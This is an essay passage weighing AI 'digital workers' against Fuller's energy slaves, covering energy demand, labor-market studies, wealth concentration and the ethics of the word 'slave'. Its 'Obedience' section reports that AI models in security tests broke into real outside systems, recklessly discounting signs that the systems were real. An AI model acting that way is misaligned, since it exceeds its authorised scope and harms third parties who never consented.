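Epoch AI tested AI on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research. In an earlier attempt, AI had failed every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the best models scored 65% on average. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November report in which newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, still fell short of the standard for employees. An AI that scores 65% could save much less than 65% of an employee's work, or none, if a colleague has to redo the missing third and check the rest.

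Defenders of the comparison can reply that Fuller's number was also a rough average, since he counted a turbine's foot-pounds even though a turbine can't lay bricks or sew a shirt. This fairly answers anyone who rejects AI workers only because the count is imprecise. But Fuller was counting energy, which he could define without considering skill. Skill is most of what people want to count in thinking, so a count that leaves it out measures something different.

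Counting AI workers can still make sense for one kind of task with a clear standard, such as checking training runs. The count would also mean more if AI could do nearly everything a person can. Shulman estimates that doubling computing has historically raised the computer industry's revenue by only a fifth of a doubling, because computers could do so few of the economy's tasks. As AI learns to do the rest, he expects each doubling of computing to at least double revenue.

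### AI workers need energy slaves

Engines added to the energy available for work, but AI uses some of it. It is therefore misleading to add AI workers to energy slaves, as Hagens does when he lists 100 billion brains after 500 billion fossil workers. Colossus 2 uses as much energy in a year as 55 million of Hagens's fossil workers supply. The table shows how many fossil workers it takes to support each AI worker.

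| Power of one AI worker | AI workers in Colossus 2 | Energy slaves needed for each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 watts | 47 million | about 1 |
| 1 kilowatt | 950,000 | 58 |
| 10 kilowatts | 95,000 | 580 |

Powering the 100 billion brains in Hagens's estimate of AI's workforce would take nearly 6 trillion energy slaves at a kilowatt per brain, more than ten times as many as he counts worldwide. At 20 watts per brain, it would take about 120 billion. His estimate is therefore possible only if chips become far more efficient.

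For now, AI's share of the world's energy is small. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that all data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. In November 2026 it projected 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase. Sharma gives the world's total energy use as 620 exajoules, or about 172,000 terawatt-hours. Data centers use 0.3% of that total, and would use 0.6% of the same total in 2030. Including the fuel that power stations waste as heat might double or triple these shares. Some of the electricity goes to work other than AI, such as streaming video and processing payments.

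Hagens is right that physical limits are already slowing AI. The IEA cites delays in grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected a "compute crunch" in which the best models would cost more and everyday users would move to smaller ones. But companies can ease these delays and shortages by building more factories and power lines. Such problems aren't evidence that the world is running out of fuel or metal, which is Hagens's main concern.

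His case is stronger over several decades. If data centers' electricity use kept growing at the rate the IEA projects to 2030, it would equal a tenth of today's total energy use by about 2050. Training could hit a limit much sooner. Sharma calculates that the computing used in the largest training runs has grown about 3.5-fold a year. If that continued until 2035 with no gain in efficiency, a single run would take about 4% of the energy the world now uses in a year. Efficiency will almost certainly improve, but it would have to improve a great deal to offset that growth.

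Shulman also accepts that there are limits, and thinks the hardest to get around is how much waste heat the Earth can release into space. His million watts per person is about 400 times what humanity uses today. If energy use grew in step with the economy at the 10 to 20% a year that Amodei imagines, it would reach that level in 33 to 63 years. Shulman expects people to respond by moving the chips into orbit.

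## Whether AI is like a servant whose work everyone shares

Fuller expected energy slaves to make everyone comfortable, including people who never owned an engine. AI could do the same only if people had some way to earn or claim a share of what it produces and the machines did what their users wanted, and neither condition is certain to be met.

### Work and wages

Engines took over lifting and hauling, but people still had to design them, run them and keep the accounts. In economists' terms, engines substituted for physical labor and complemented mental labor. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, points out that AI increasingly substitutes for mental labor too, and calls it "synthetic labor". The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes how the Industrial Revolution let people climb a "cognitive ladder" to work that needed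 more intelligence. He worries that this time there may be no such work left for people to move into.

Sequoia Capital answers with the history of farming. Over 75% of American workers farmed in 1800 and about 1% do now, yet their descendants found work in jobs that didn't exist then, such as radiologist and flight attendant. The firm admits in its essay that many people lost out along the way. By its figures, output per worker in Britain rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages after inflation) rose only 12%. The economic historian Robert Allen named this period "Engels' pause". Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose 90% and real wages rose 123%.

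By Sequoia Capital's own figures, output per worker grew about 2.8-fold over the full 120 years and real wages 2.5-fold, so in 1900 wages were still about 10% short of keeping pace. That doesn't quite support its claim that wages "caught up to productivity, and then outran it". British workers were much better off by 1900, but the bad stretch had lasted 60 years, longer than most working lives. Sequoia Capital thinks the change could take as little as five years this time, which would leave far less time to retrain.

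The farming example also depends on people having other skills to sell. A farmhand who lost his job to a tractor could still read, count and deal with customers. Sequoia Capital replies that thinking was never uniquely human, since animals think, and that machines already beat people at other human skills, such as making fire. But the objection is about which skills employers will still pay for. The same essay gives a better answer, that people will go on choosing goals, taking responsibility and earning each other's trust. It's true that a person has to sign a treaty even if a machine drafts it, but very few people make a living from work like that.

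Horses supplied only muscle power, which engines could also supply. In his 2025 essay *Horses*, Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, points out that engines improved steadily for two centuries but replaced horses suddenly, once the engines were good enough. He thinks AI could overtake human workers just as abruptly. In *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s*, a 2026 blog post, the economist Brad DeLong quotes figures from the journalist Annie Lowrey showing that American farms had 26.5 million horses and mules in 1915 and 700,000 a century later, a fall of 97%.

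DeLong also explains where horsepower came from. James Watt needed a way to sell steam engines to mine owners and millers, who knew what a team of horses could do but had no use for foot-pounds. He watched a horse walk in a circle to turn a mill wheel and estimated its pull:

2.4 turns a minute × 75.4 feet a turn × 180 pounds = about 32,600 foot-pounds a minute

James Watt's estimate of a horse's power comes to 543 foot-pounds a second, and the standard horsepower became 550. Customers could use the unit to see how many horses an engine would replace. Fuller built the energy slave in much the same way, with a man in place of the horse, but he used it to show how much people had gained. An employer can read a count of "digital workers" as Watt's customers read horsepower, as the number of workers the technology would replace.

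Engines ruined horse breeders but made coal owners rich, because each improvement created more uses for coal. DeLong asks whether workers are more like coal or horses. He thinks software engineers, many analysts and some doctors and designers are more like coal for now, because AI lets them do more and can raise demand for their services. In the long run, he sees no reason that knowledge work will avoid what happened to farming and clerical work.

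*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll data up to June 2026 from American firms that together employed between 3.5 and 5 million people each month. Employment at these firms had grown by about 6% since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but by only about 4% in the occupations most exposed to AI. These firms have therefore not had mass job losses so far.

Workers aged 22 to 25 did worse. Their employment fell about 11% in the more exposed occupations and rose about 10% in the others, which left the exposed group 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Employment fell mostly because companies hired fewer young people, and base pay hardly changed. The losses were mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they use it mainly to support their own work.

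Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, the gap shrinks after adjusting for education, and it is larger in the payroll data than in national surveys. Their summary of the study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, reports that young workers lost ground in jobs that rely on textbook knowledge and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in jobs that rely on practice. This fits the worry about the cognitive ladder. If companies stop hiring beginners, it's unclear where the next generation of experienced workers will come from.

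Other research from 2026 is mixed. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) used share prices to estimate which American firms were most exposed to AI agents, and found that these firms later posted fewer jobs, with the drop mainly in non-senior roles. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) studied 41 countries and found that companies adopting AI had a smaller share of junior staff afterward, but mainly because they employed more senior people, which looks more like coal than horses. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among new American graduates in the summer of 2026. The payroll gap could still be real, since a graduate who wanted a programming job but took one in a shop counts as employed.

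### Who owns the workers

"Energy slaves per person" is an average, so it doesn't show who commands them. Fuller's map counted a factory owner and a tenant with one light bulb as each having the American average of about 150.

The tenant still gained from the factory's engines because goods got cheaper and the factory needed workers. AI could make goods and services cheaper while reducing the need for workers.

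Drago and Laine (2025) build their argument in *The Intelligence Curse* on that possibility. They compare artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most paid work, to oil. Governments that get their income from oil often neglect schools and public services, because that income doesn't depend on having productive citizens. Drago and Laine expect companies and governments that get their income from AI to face the same temptation. They think powerful institutions look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits and can threaten those institutions' hold on power.

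Drago and Laine also describe how companies might get there. In their example, an AI system in 2030 does a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. At first, most companies hire fewer juniors rather than fire anyone. Later systems replace more senior employees. The first step, published in April 2025, closely resembles the pattern in the payroll data. The later steps are still speculation, and by the middle of 2026 experienced workers had seen no comparable decline.

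Carvalho makes a similar argument from history. Owners of capital have always needed workers, and after industrialization, governments built welfare states partly to head off revolution. If machines do the work and the fighting, the rich have less reason to pay for public schools or a basic income. He adds that a few AI companies could control much of the world's cognitive labor and threaten to withdraw it from a country. Fossil fuels carry the same danger, as importers found when oil producers cut supplies in the 1970s. Carvalho presents all this as an unlikely worst case.

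The main reply is that competition will make AI so cheap that owning it won't matter much. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance falls by a factor of 3 to 1,000 a year, depending on the task and the level. Epoch AI's estimate from September 2026 is a factor of about 13. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best models anyone can download and run on a home computer's graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less. A company can't keep charging high prices for a model if people will soon be able to run an equally good one at home.

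These price drops are good evidence against a lasting monopoly on any particular level of ability. But they also make workers cheaper to replace. If the $10,000 system in Drago and Laine's example got 13 times cheaper every year, it would cost about $770 after one year and $59 after two. A nearly free AI tutor would benefit a family, but the parents would still need money for rent if they lost their jobs. Carvalho accepts that cheap AI would reduce the power of AI companies, but says owners could still stop needing workers.

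Low prices haven't prevented revenue from concentrating in a few companies either. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts revenue per employee in May 2026 at roughly $14 million for Anthropic and $6.5 million for OpenAI, more than at any other large public tech company. Much of this revenue is spent on chips and electricity rather than kept as profit, but the figures show how few employees a company needs to sell a great deal of cognitive labor.

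Drago and Laine's best case is a richer and more unequal Norway, where oil wealth reaches everyone but people have little chance of changing their social position. Norway is also a good reason to doubt that the curse is inevitable. People who don't work can still vote, and pensioners in many democracies have won generous public spending that way. Fuller's plan to give everyone who lost a job a lifelong fellowship would need that kind of political support. Carvalho answers that great wealth buys influence over elections, the media and the tax system, so voters would have to act before they lost most of their bargaining power at work.

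### Obedience

Energy has no aims, and an engine can break down or explode but won't look for another way to finish the job. AI agents can find their own way around obstacles, which is partly why people pay for them.

An essay published by the World Economic Forum (2018) described a conflict between building ever smarter machines and hoping for ever better slaves. Incidents that Anthropic reported in September 2026 show a limited version of this conflict. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, its Claude models broke into real outside systems on four occasions during security tests. The instructions described a simulation, but a setup error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempt to hide their actions.

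People had asked the models to break into systems and had made the setup error, so this wasn't a rebellion. But the harm fell on outsiders who hadn't agreed to take part, and a more careful human tester might have stopped to check. Like the slave owners in *Futurism II*, AI users depend on their workers to understand what they want, and when the workers misunderstand, users need access limits and supervision. A count of AI workers leaves out the effort these safeguards take.

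### The word "slave"

People were counting machines as workers, and calling them slaves, long before Fuller. Mouhot (2010), in *Past connections and present similarities in slave ownership and fossil fuel usage*, gives several examples. In 1832 the former American president John Quincy Adams told Congress that Britain's machines in 1815 had done the manual labor of 200 million people. In 1851 Robert Dale Owen wrote that Britain had in effect imported 200 million "powerful and passive slaves" from the world of invention. Oscar Wilde wrote in 1891 that the future of the world depended on "the slavery of the machine", because human slavery was wrong and somebody had to do the unpleasant work. (Mouhot dates Fuller's own term to the early 1950s, about ten years too late.)

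Mouhot, a historian, uses the comparison to criticize the way people live now. Enslaved people and fuel-burning machines both freed others from chores, and both created a dependence that was hard to give up. He accepts that coal and oil can't suffer, but argues that the suffering climate change causes people is now morally comparable to the suffering slavery caused.

The journalist Keith Kloor (2012), in *A Tortured Analogy*, found the comparison forced and doubted that it would help persuade anyone to act on climate change. The economic historian Klas Rönnbäck (2013), in *Slave ownership and fossil fuel usage*, makes the more precise objection that slave owners exploited people directly and on purpose, whereas drivers harm others indirectly and mostly without meaning to. He thinks the comparison works better with people who bought slave-produced sugar or cotton. Mouhot mentions those buyers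 only in passing. Rönnbäck's distinction is convincing, and it supports a much milder accusation than the one Mouhot wanted to make.

With AI, the word "slave" also raises the question of whether the machine could be a victim. Joanna Bryson (2010), in *Robots Should Be Slaves*, argued that it shouldn't be. By slaves she meant "servants you own", not "people you own", and her definition of a robot included digital assistants. She worried that people who treated machines as persons would spend time and affection on them that other people needed, and that companies and armies would blame their own decisions on machines. She held that the people who make and use a robot are responsible for its actions, as with any other tool. That would make Anthropic and the organizers of its tests, rather than Claude, responsible for the break-ins.

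In *Clones should not be slaves* (2015), Bryson writes that she stopped using the slogan in talks after realizing that nobody can use the word "slave" without invoking its human history. She had taken it for granted that no human can be a slave, so she thought her earlier title would obviously mean that robots aren't human. In Molinsky's podcast episode *The Robot Uprising*, she says she regrets the slogan because people thought she was saying that robots could be human and that we should treat them badly anyway.

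Bryson still argues that nobody should build anything with moral claims of its own, because companies will own whatever they manufacture and owning such a thing is wrong. In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, she describes this as a duty "not to build AI we are obliged to".

The philosopher Stephen Petersen takes the opposite view in *The ethics of robot servitude*. He thinks it could be acceptable to build machines with human-level intelligence and use them as unpaid labor, even if their designers made them want to serve. The same reasoning seems to allow breeding humans who enjoy servitude, and Petersen admits that few ethical theories can easily explain why that would be wrong. Gregory Hampton, who teaches literature at Howard University, raises a different problem in the podcast. He thinks treating anything as a slave has side effects on the owner, even if the thing feels nothing.

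More recently, some philosophers and AI researchers have argued that we should investigate now whether AI systems have interests of their own. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues say there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious, or have morally important goals of their own, in the near future. They don't claim that any current system is conscious or has such goals. They want companies to acknowledge the issue, look for evidence in their own systems, and prepare policies in case they find it.

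Bryson has good reason to distrust people's instincts here. In the 1990s she worked on a humanoid robot that didn't function, and colleagues still told her it would be wrong to unplug it. People can also make the opposite mistake. Hampton points out that defenders of slavery insisted the people they owned weren't human or intelligent. Bryson's rule against building machines with moral claims only works if developers can recognize such machines, and they have no agreed test. Because so many agents are expected, a single design decision could harm an enormous number of them if they did have interests.
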